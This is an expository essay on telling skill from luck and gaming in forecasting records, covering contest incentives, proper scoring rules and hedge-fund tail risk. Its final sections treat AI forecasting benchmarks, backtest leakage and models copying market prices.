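Forecasting records can show the same pattern when some forecasters' questions are more closely linked than others'. Suppose that half the forecasters in a field are right 80% of the time and the other half guess, and that an observer sees only their scores. Half of each group answer ten independent questions. The rest answer ten questions that all depend on a single fact, so they get either all ten right or all ten wrong.

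| Correct calls out of ten | Probability that the forecaster is able |
|---|---|
| 7 | 63% |
| 8 | 87% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 10 | 64% |

Ten hits still raise the probability of ability above its starting value of 50%, but nine hits raise it much more, because only someone who passed nine separate tests could have got nine. This reversal requires that some records depend more on a single piece of luck than others, and that the observer doesn't know which ones. If the observer could tell them apart, ten hits on independent questions would give a probability of 99%. With these two levels of ability, nine hits are better evidence than ten once more than about one record in 160 is linked.

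In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms and found a related effect. Each firm's performance was its skill, either 0 or 1, plus a random amount of luck that it kept for life. In every period, new firms replaced the worst 10%. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck came from a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible, the share rose at first and then fell back towards its initial 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

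One unit of skill makes little difference to someone whose luck adds ten. When luck follows a bell curve, 76% of those who perform above 1 are skilled, as are 94% of those above 3. With the long-tailed distribution in the simulation, the figures are 67% and 59%, and only 53% of those above 10 are skilled.

Both conditions are necessary. When Denrell, Liu and Le Mens gave each firm new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms always rose, even with long tails, because each period was a separate test. Investors' fortunes may well meet both conditions, since one enormous gain can keep an investor at the top of the rankings for years. A count of correct calls has no long tail, since it can't exceed the number of calls made, but a forecaster's luck can persist if the same factor affects her questions.

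Success may also make later success easier. Denrell, Liu and Maslach imagine two venture capital managers, Robin, whose fund does well from the start, and Grace, whose fund does badly for three years and then well. Robin's early success attracts better start-ups, so her later success is weaker evidence of skill. Suppose a capable manager has a 60% chance of succeeding at first and a weak one has a 40% chance. After a success, the capable manager's chance rises to 70% and the weak one's to 59.5%. After a failure, their chances fall to 50% and 5%. If half of managers are capable, someone who succeeds twice is 64% likely to be capable, while someone who fails and then succeeds is 87% likely to be.

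They found signs of this among Canadian hockey players. Those who reached the National Hockey League without being picked for the junior league scored more points and earned more than those who had been picked. Denrell and Liu show in *The Outcome-Quality Dip* that products with a larger market share may also be worse on average if buyers care about popularity as well as quality. Early hits don't make the next election easier to call, so this explanation applies better to famous investors than to people who forecast events they can't influence.

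### How many questions separate skill from luck

It takes far fewer questions to tell a good forecaster from a coin-flipper than from another competent forecaster. With 18 independent questions, a test that mistakes a coin-flipper for a good forecaster no more than 5% of the time has an 87% chance of detecting someone who is right 80% of the time.

Suppose that two forecasters answer the same questions and that the better one has a true advantage of 0.02 in the Brier score. On any single question the difference between their scores varies widely, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.2. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√n. A one-sided 5% test counts the first forecaster as better if her observed advantage is more than 1.645 standard errors. To pass it 80% of the time, she needs a true advantage another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold.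 Setting 0.02 equal to 2.487 standard errors gives

n = (2.487 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 620

With only ten questions, the same test would detect her advantage about 9% of the time, hardly more often than it would falsely detect one if the two were equally good.

The number of questions needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the assumed value of 0.2 matters. On events with an 80% chance, a forecaster who always says 80% has an advantage of 0.02 over a rival who is always 14 points off. The standard deviation in that case is only 0.11, and about 200 questions are enough. A standard deviation of 0.2 fits two forecasters who typically disagree by about 25 points on such events, with each sometimes closer to the truth.

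The calculation also assumes that someone chose the two forecasters and the number of questions before seeing any results. If the forecaster was picked as the best of a large field, a simple precaution is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates (the Bonferroni correction). The table shows how many questions a given candidate then needs for an 80% chance of passing a comparison with a fixed rival, such as a market price.

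| True Brier advantage | Named in advance | One of 50 candidates | One of 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,470 | 6,180 | 8,980 |
| 0.02 | 620 | 1,550 | 2,250 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 250 | 360 |

Halving a forecaster's advantage quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it, while going from one candidate to 1,024 multiplies that number by less than four. A small difference in skill is therefore a bigger obstacle than a large field, provided that someone has kept every candidate's record. When nobody knows how many candidates there were, it is safer to set aside the winner's record and test them on 620 new questions, or more if a common factor affects some of the answers.

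## Gaming: a better record without better knowledge

Giving a forecaster 620 new questions guards against luck, but is much less useful if she can choose which ones to answer. Gaming means improving a record by means other than knowing more about the questions. The definition includes unintentional improvements because readers can seldom tell what was intended, and because omitting a miss distorts the hit rate equally whether someone forgot it or deleted it.

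A scoring rule can also distort forecasts without anybody planning it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined a version of the Brier score that Good Judgment Open used, which averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52. A forecaster who knows the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks.

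On a real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, the crowd's forecasts started too high, broadly as this incentive would suggest. Sempere and Lawsen don't think anyone consciously responded to the incentive. Forecasters may treat their scores as feedback and repeat whatever earned good ones.

### Choosing the questions

Suppose a forecaster knows the exact probability of every outcome she is asked about. On half the questions the likelier outcome has a 95% chance, and on the other half it has a 55% chance. If she answers five of each kind, always picking the likelier outcome, her chance of getting all ten right is 4%. If she answers ten of the 95% questions instead, it is 60%, although she knows no more than before.

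Average scores reward this kind of choice. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone whose average Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is below 50%, should answer only questions with a probability below p or above 1 − p. A calibrated forecaster who has made hundreds of calls at 80% has an average of about 0.16, so she should skip everything between 20% and 80%. After the ten-call record her average is 0.04, and she should answer only if she is at least 96% sure. Answering a question at 70% would worsen her average even if she turned out to be right.

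Comparing her with the crowd doesn't remove the problem. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and she knows for certain that it won't happen, her Brier score on that question beats the crowd's by only 0.0025. If her average lead is larger than that, submitting her forecast will reduce it. A platform can add up the leads instead of averaging them, but then people gain by copying the crowd on questions they know nothing about.

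Skipping questions can let forecasters focus on the subjects they know best, and a client who needs a forecast of wheat prices loses nothing if the wheat expert declines to discuss elections. But it becomes misleading when readers treat a forecaster's hit rate on self-selected questions as a guide to how the forecaster would do on questions somebody else chooses.

A forecaster who answers only easy questions does little or no better than a simple baseline on the same questions. Stated probabilities near 100% are another clue that the questions were easy. Ten honest calls at 99% have a 90% chance of all being right, so a perfect record passes the test for underconfidence but hardly distinguishes the forecaster from anyone else who found the answers obvious.

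Deleting misses leaves a different trace. Suppose the forecaster makes honest calls, some at 60% and some at 90%, and deletes every miss. All the remaining calls will be right, including those she made at 60%. If five calls remain at each level, the stated probabilities imply only a 4.6% chance of a perfect record. Severe underconfidence would look the same, so a gap in the list is better evidence. Someone who is right 80% of the time needs 12.5 calls, on average, to collect ten hits, and someone who guesses by flipping a coin needs 20. If the forecaster numbers and dates her calls in public before the answers are known, readers can count the missing ones.

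A record can also lack misses because they haven't happened yet. Suppose someone predicts that each of 20 events will happen within five years, and each event that hasn't yet happened has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. After two years he can expect about four hits and no misses, because these predictions can't fail before the deadline. After five years he can expect about eight hits and twelve misses. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster who saw this advantage in a question about whether the US government would sue a big technology company. If the answer was "yes", he would soon earn a lot of points. If it was "no", the question wouldn't resolve for years, and by then he probably wouldn't care. This tactic leaves a record in which every resolved question has the same answer and many others remain open.

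Vague wording can prevent misses altogether. "The government will come under growing pressure" is true of almost any government in almost any month. Less vague wording can still let a forecaster explain away some of her misses. If she is right 80% of the time but can explain away half her misses, her apparent hit rate is 90%, and her chance of a perfect record on ten calls rises from 11% to 35%. To detect this, a reader can ask what would have counted as a miss, or have someone who doesn't know her grade the calls and compare those grades with hers.

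Questions that look precise can also cause disputes. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* reports on a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions. One question asked whether Nancy Pelosi would announce plans to retire. The journalist Matt Yglesias, who wrote it, scored it as true, but Pelosi had said only that she would step down as the Democrats' leader in the House. After a participant pointed out this and similar problems, a revised set of answers changed who finished third, fourth and fifth, and the organizers gave prizes to everyone who had finished in the top five on either set. Answers can be disputed even in a contest run by neutral organizers, so a forecaster who grades her own calls has plenty of room to score them generously.

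### Betting on a shared factor

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty if a forecaster wants the best expected score, but most contests give the prize to whoever finishes first, which calls for a different strategy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. One believes the event has an 80% chance and knows her rival will say 90%. If she honestly says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Saying 95% would raise that to 80%, because she would then win if the event happened.

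Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler modelled this kind of contest in 2007. In the model, each forecaster cares partly about the score and partly about beating the other, and more competitive forecasters state more extreme probabilities. In *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, LeCompte summarizes the practical advice, which is to move competitors' probabilities back towards 50%, and adds that the forecasters may be unaware of their bias.

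A shared factor makes the incentive much stronger, because one gamble can improve the answers to many questions. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin flipped out of sight. If it lands heads, every coin in a long series will have a two-thirds chance of heads. If it lands tails, each will have a one-third chance. Before the series begins, the right forecast for each coin is 50%. The table gives the expected log score per flip for an honest forecaster and for two gamblers who each assume they know how the hidden coin landed.

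| Forecast for heads | Hidden coin is heads | Hidden coin is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| One-third | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| One-half | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average, but whichever way the hidden coin lands, one of the gamblers can expect to beat her. With ten flips she comes first only if exactly five are heads, which has a 14% chance. Adding more flips lowers her chance of winning, to about 4% with 100 flips, because they all depend on the same hidden coin.

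An election forecaster can gamble in the same way. In the earlier polling example, each call had a 90% chance of being right in four elections out of five and a 40% chance in the fifth, when the polls were wrong, so the honest probability was 80%. A rival who ignores the risk of a polling error and says 90% can expect a better log score than the honest forecaster when the polls are sound (−0.33 per call, against −0.36) and a much worse score when they are wrong (−1.42 against −1.05). His expected score across all elections is worse, at −0.54 against −0.50. But if all ten calls turn out right, his total is −1.05 and hers is −2.23, so he wins the contest.

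Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon who won the 2022 contest, told Astral Codex Ten that he had tried to maximize his chance of winning. He thought the other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have in isolation, reasoning that "last place was no worse than second". He thinks he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia hadn't invaded.

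Kupyn deserves credit for his judgement about Russia, which was correct and unusual. But the contest counted it several times, so his score can't show how well he would have done on 71 unrelated questions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, also saw the incentive. He wrote on his entry that he was being deliberately overconfident because the organizer had promised the winner eternal glory. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle, who built a model of what his competitors were likely to submit.

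Even when questions are unrelated, distorting a few answers can help. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. Answering honestly, she finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. The best distortion of one answer raised this to 16.2%, and the best distortion of two raised it to 17.3%. These gains are probably a little too high, because each is the best of many simulated strategies and each estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The advantage of distorting a single answer mostly disappeared after about ten questions. The honest forecaster's 13.46% may be more striking than the gains from distortion, since someone with no advantage over the field would finish in the top three about 10% of the time.

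A contestant can also gain by making rivals worse. Sempere and Lawsen mention puppet accounts that enter bad forecasts to lower the average. They also mention a top forecaster who posted fewer comments over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realizing that not sharing gave them an advantage. Fake polls are more aggressive. In 2017 a supposed polling firm called Delphi Analytica reported that the musician Kid Rock was ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who investigated thought the culprits mainly wanted to fool the press, but anyone who knew the poll was fake could have made money.

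Contests sometimes encourage too little confidence. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show that a forecaster who is far ahead can improve her chance of winning by moving her probabilities towards everybody else's. They compare this to a sports team that slows the game down to protect its lead. They also prove that this distortion can persist however many questions there are, although many people had assumed that such distortions disappear as the number grows.

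Suppose our forecaster is right 80% of the time and her only rival says 50% to everything. If she honestly says 80% on ten independent questions, her Brier score will be worse than his if she misses four or more, which happens 12% of the time. If she says 65% instead, she loses only if she misses five or more, which happens 3% of the time. Saying 65% worsens her expected score but makes her more likely to win. The ten-call record may have a similar explanation, in which a forecaster who believed 95% said 80% to be safe against weak rivals. She would have to know that they were weak, however. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be nearly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and both have a chance of winning.

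### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes completely determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. For a single question with n contestants, each contestant's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. A contestant can't affect anyone else's score, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score, and the Brier score makes honesty the way to do that. With several questions, the organizers average these chances. The method works even if all the questions depend on a shared factor.

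The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses in a large field. Even against a single rival who says 50%, a forecaster who correctly puts the probability at 80% has only a 54.5% overall chance of winning. With n contestants, her chance is at most 2/n, or about 0.4% in a field of 508. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, its chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100%, but only if the questions are independent. It also guarantees honest forecasts only if the contestants believe the questions are independent, so it doesn't solve the problem of a shared factor.

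The lotteries also need many questions. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the number needed grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of contestants, compared with log n for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest. Going from 500 contestants to 1,000 would raise the requirement by about 11% in the ordinary contest and 122% in the lottery. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) presents a contest that needs only about log n questions, but it makes forecasters only approximately honest and also adds randomness to the choice of winner. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no important competition that has used either method.

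They propose scoring forecasters against a combined forecast from other contestants instead of against the outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible score under the usual method through bad luck. The combined forecast gives more weight to contestants who have done well on the other questions. On real forecasting data, this method predicted performance on new questions better than the usual ranking did. But the theory assumes that the questions are independent. In a year like 2022, people who had bet on an invasion would have done well on many questions and gained a large influence on the combined forecast, which might then have favoured others who made the same bet.

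Paleka and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, testing forecasters over several periods that don't share the same hidden fact. In the coin example, with one hidden coin and a long series, a gambler who always assumes heads beats the honest forecaster half the time. With ten hidden coins, each with its own long series, he wins only if at least eight land heads, which has a 5.5% chance.

### Records that stay clean until a rare loss

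A put option on a share index pays its buyer if the index falls below a stated level. The seller collects a fee upfront and usually owes nothing later, but may owe an enormous amount after a crash. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, describes a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that sold such options. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, the fund would have turned $100 million in 1992 into $2.7 billion by 1999 without a losing year. Buying and holding the S&P 500 index would have produced $367 million.

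An investor who saw only those returns would have had little reason to suspect anything, because the fund's risk hadn't yet produced a loss. Waiting for more data may not help. Lo calculates that it takes 475 years of observations to estimate the frequency of an event that has a 5% chance each year with a standard error of one percentage point.

The usual way of paying fund managers makes such strategies attractive. Foster and Young (2008) report in *The Hedge Fund Game* that most hedge funds charge a management fee, typically 1% to 2% of the money invested, and that the most common bonus is 20% of any return above a benchmark. The funds also don't have to tell investors how they made their returns.

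Suppose a manager with no skill has £100 million and bets all of it every year. Each bet has a 90% chance of gaining 11.1% and a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected profit is zero. If he charges a 2% management fee and a bonus of 20% of any return above a benchmark of zero, he earns £4.2 million in the first year when he wins. He has a 59% chance of lasting five years without a loss, and until the loss comes, his returns look exactly like those of a skilled manager who reliably makes 11.1% a year.

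Foster and Young prove that if there is no penalty for poor results, unskilled managers can earn at least as much in fees per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled. Delaying bonuses or making managers invest their own money doesn't solve the problem. A later paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, shows that no payment scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using their returns alone, so investors have to know what the managers are doing with the money.

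A forecaster can also improve a record by overstating probabilities. Suppose that a financial crash has a 1% chance of happening each month, independently of other months. An honest forecaster gives "no crash" 99% every month, and a bolder one gives it 99.9%. In a month without a crash, the honest forecaster's log score is ln 0.99, or −0.0101, and the bolder one's is ln 0.999, or −0.0010. The bolder forecaster's lead grows by about 0.009 each month until a crash happens.

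| Quiet months | Chance of this many | Bolder forecaster's lead | Bayes factor in his favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 36 | 70% | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 120 | 30% | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 240 | 9% | 2.17 | 8.8 |

After three years there is a 70% chance that he is still ahead and that neither forecaster has a miss. In a crash he scores −6.91 and the honest forecaster scores −4.61. The difference of 2.30 is seven times his 36-month lead, and he would need more than 21 years without a crash to build a lead that large. On average he loses 0.014 a month relative to the honest forecaster, even though he is ahead in most three-year records.

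The log score is still working as it should. It is proper, so the honest forecaster has the better expected score, but that expectation includes months with crashes, which a crash-free record leaves out. The Bayes factor of 1.4 shows that 36 quiet months are weak evidence, so the ranking is misleading without the size of the lead.

The same bias affects every strictly proper score, because a hit always scores better at a higher probability. If there are no misses, the forecaster who was most confident on every question comes first, whether or not that confidence was justified. The next table compares forecasters who made the same ten correct calls at different probabilities and shows how a miss on an eleventh call would change their total log scores.

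| Stated probability | Ten hits | Ten hits and one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −2.23 | −3.84 |
| 90% | −1.05 | −3.36 |
| 95% | −0.51 | −3.51 |
| 99% | −0.10 | −4.71 |
| 100% | 0 | minus infinity |

A single miss moves the 99% forecaster from second place to fourth and the 100% forecaster from first to last. Adding an imaginary miss to any unbroken record is a useful check because it shows how much the ranking depends on there having been no misses, though it doesn't show which probability was right.

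Forecasters are easier to check than hedge funds in one respect, because their probabilities are visible while a fund's bets may not be. It also helps to ask about many rare events instead of waiting for one. If someone gives 0.1% to each of 300 independent events that really have a 1% chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. But rare disasters often arrive together. Lo points out that investments that seem unrelated in normal times can become closely linked in a crisis, as they did in the summer of 1998. Three hundred questions about different companies may therefore all depend on whether there is a crash.

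### Passing a calibration test in ignorance

An ignorant forecaster can be well calibrated by stating the base rate every time, but this fails if the base rate changes. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that there is a forecasting method that is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the outcomes to make it fail.

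The forecaster has to choose partly at random. If the opponent could work out each day's forecast in advance, he would make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. It would then rain every time the forecast was 30% and never when it was 70%. The proof assumes that the opponent chooses the weather without seeing that day's random choice, and that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

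One simple version of the method allows only 11 forecasts, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For each value, the forecaster tracks whether it has rained more or less often than forecast on the days he used it. If a value has been exactly right so far, or he hasn't used it yet, he uses that one. Otherwise, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low, there must be two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low and the higher too high.

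He picks one of those two values at random. Rain would increase the error of the lower value and reduce that of the higher one, and a dry day would do the reverse. By picking the value with the smaller error more often, he can make these expected changes almost cancel, whatever the weather. His errors therefore grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts. Even if he knows nothing about rain, the average gap between his probabilities and the observed frequencies shrinks to about the distance between the allowed values.

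This takes many forecasts. Ten forecasts spread over 11 values would use most of the values once or not at all, and a single forecast of 30% can't come true 30% of the time. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of long records that look well calibrated, and has little to do with short ones that look perfect. The method also wouldn't produce the ten-call record, with its ten forecasts of 80% in a row, because after the first hit it would treat 80% as too low and move to another value.

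Comparing forecasters reveals this kind of gaming. In the earlier example of the rainy town, one forecaster said 50% every day and the other said 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest. Both were perfectly calibrated. But on the days when the second forecaster said 90%, the first forecaster's 50% was far too low, and on the other days it was far too high. Splitting the second forecaster's record by the first's forecasts reveals no such errors, because the first gave the same forecast every day. Their total log scores differ by 37, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 10¹⁶ in favour of the second.

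Such a comparison needs at least one forecaster who knows something, because if two ignorant people compete, one of them will still come first. It helps to include a tough standard such as a market price. A prize for coming first would also bring back the incentive to gamble on a shared factor. Witkowski and colleagues describe an alternative, proposed by Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak in 2004, that pays each forecaster the difference between her own proper score and the average of everyone else's. She earns little from a narrow win and can lose a lot by being reckless, so to get the highest expected payment she should say what she believes.

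## AI systems that forecast events

An AI forecasting system is usually a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that has it search for information, weigh several arguments and estimate a probability. It can answer thousands of questions in the time a person needs for a few, which makes skill easier to tell from luck. But the model's training data may include the outcomes, or the system may have found someone else's forecast and repeated it. Either can produce an excellent record even if nobody means to deceive.

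### Results at the end of 2026

The best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round includes 250 "market questions" from four forecasting platforms and 250 "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the overall score weights both kinds equally.

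In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. A test of whether the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

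The Institute added that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that its method of accounting for the time since then grows less reliable as more time passes, and that the results fit AI matching superforecasters better than AI leading them. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

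Newer evidence comes from Metaculus, which pits AI systems, or bots, against its professional forecasters. The table shows the bot team's average score per question, where zero would mean a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the p-values for the first four seasons.

| Season | Bots against professionals | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
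| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | not significant |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 0.935 |

The last p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference in summer 2026 could plausibly have been as much as 6 points in either direction. That range is too wide to show who was better, but a deficit like the 20 points of mid-2025 is well outside it. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

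The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, is open to people and bots. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. By July it had fallen to 40th in the summer contest, which was still under way, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on 20 August a different bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. Fifty questions are far too few to rank forecasters this closely matched.

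All these results concern ordinary questions about whether something will happen. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse when the Institute tried conditional questions about a year ago, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

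### Backtests that give away the answer

Live tests are slow because the events have to happen first. Developers therefore often use backtests, in which they ask a system to forecast past events as if from a date before they happened. Several papers claim, based on backtests, that AI matches superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives reasons to distrust those claims, one of which is that many of the papers report leakage.

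A forecasting question can give away its own answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be "yes", because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was "no". Similarly, suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher put the question to an AI system in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could have a final answer in 2025 only if it was "no".

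At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset gave away their answers, as did at least 10% in another. Leaks at these rates raise an average score only slightly. If 10% of the questions give away their answers, a forecaster who would otherwise be right 80% of the time is right 82% of the time, and her chance of getting ten out of ten rises from 11% to 14%.

Questions written from old news reports can be much worse, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset it came from were too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. They also found that simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of the questions correctly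 by exploiting patterns in how the questions were written.

A program with no information about the future could therefore match our calibrated forecaster's 80% hit rate, and ten hits on these questions would give no reason to favour her over the program.

Web search can also reveal an event's outcome to a system that is supposed to forecast it. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but the dates are unreliable, and text, comments and sidebars are added to old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages dated before that month. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

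Search results can hint at later events even when every page has the right date, if the search engine ranks pages using later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Deleting pages that mention later events would not fix this. Searching an archive of dated news pages with a simple or old ranking method would be safer, although the forecasting system might find less of the information it legitimately needs.

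Finally, researchers may not know when a model's training data end. Companies publish a cutoff date to warn users about stale answers, not as a guarantee for forecasting tests. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting that November between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting. (This may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit that October.) The safest choice is to use only questions that were still open when the company released the model, and to check that nobody has since added later facts to its standing instructions.

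### How much leakage is worth

Evaluators often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, they suspect that its training data included the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by as much as 0.061 in the Brier score.

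A model's information is most current near its training cutoff and then goes stale, so it can legitimately forecast events close to the cutoff better than later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate this advantage from memorized answers. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on events before its cutoff, its score without memorized answers could be anything from 0.10, if nothing leaked, to 1. Testing it on more questions of the same kind would not narrow the range.

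They also work out how partial memory affects a score. Suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the honest error. Since the Brier score squares the error, leakage improves it by

honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

When the penalty is the squared error, moving a forecast halfway to the correct answer removes three-quarters of it. The gain is largest on questions where the forecast without leakage would have been badly wrong, so a small amount of leakage can greatly improve a record.

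Suppose that, without leakage, an AI system would make ten calls at 80% each and get eight right. If leakage moves every forecast 40% of the way to the outcome, the eight hits rise from 80% to 88%. On the two misses, the probability of what happened rises from 20% to 52%, which turns both into hits. The system now has ten out of ten at an average stated probability of 81%. If those probabilities were right, an unbroken record would have had a 9.7% chance, close to the 10.7% for our ten-call record. Partial leakage can therefore look much like the underconfidence of a good forecaster.

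To measure how much real models are affected, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5, on texts that differed only in whether news-style documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One document improved the Brier score of the copy trained with the outcomes by about 0.01 on a question, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The two copies did equally well on questions with no such documents.

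With 64 documents, the average value of w was 0.42, slightly higher than in the example. But on the fifth of questions where the honest forecasts were worst, the average was only about 0.16, too low to turn a forecast that gave the true outcome a 20% chance into a correct call. Leakage this uneven would leave many wrong calls uncorrected.

The twin models also provided a test of two ways to measure leakage. One looks for a sudden change at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorized answers stop abruptly. The other compares the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. The first method measured a jump of 0.052 in the contaminated copy, more than twice the true average inflation of 0.024. It overestimated because most of the planted answers were "no", so the copy also leaned towards "no" on later questions and scored worse after the cutoff.

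Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among leading models. GPT-5.5's scores dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that related models had made in real time. Relative to models from other companies, its scores dropped by only 0.034, which was not significant, and three other models showed no significant drop at their own cutoffs. However, those comparisons could not reliably detect drops smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. The best AI system on ForecastBench beats market prices by about 0.02, so undetected leakage could easily be larger than the advantage a backtest is supposed to measure.

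### Copying the market price

Outcomes can't leak into a live test because nobody knows them yet. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes ForecastBench results, gives this as a reason to trust the benchmark. But ForecastBench's market questions include a price taken from the source platform ten days before the forecasts are due, and a system that repeats this price will score well without adding anything to it.

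Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* offers some evidence of this. It cites the Institute's finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model had been shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the figure comes from the Institute, which is on the other side of the dispute.

In August 2026 the pseudonymous writer Dominus examined 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the Brier scores of the 527 entries with at least 50 such questions each to the market's. Some entries would look better or worse than the market by luck alone, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the entries it flags. It flagged 442 as worse than the market and none as better.

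Without the correction, about 13 of the 527 would have appeared significantly better than the market even if all of them had been exactly as good as it. Only two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, whom the Institute recruited as a standard of comparison in 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out in July because it was already at the top of the table, so only questions that resolved after that would be a fresh test.

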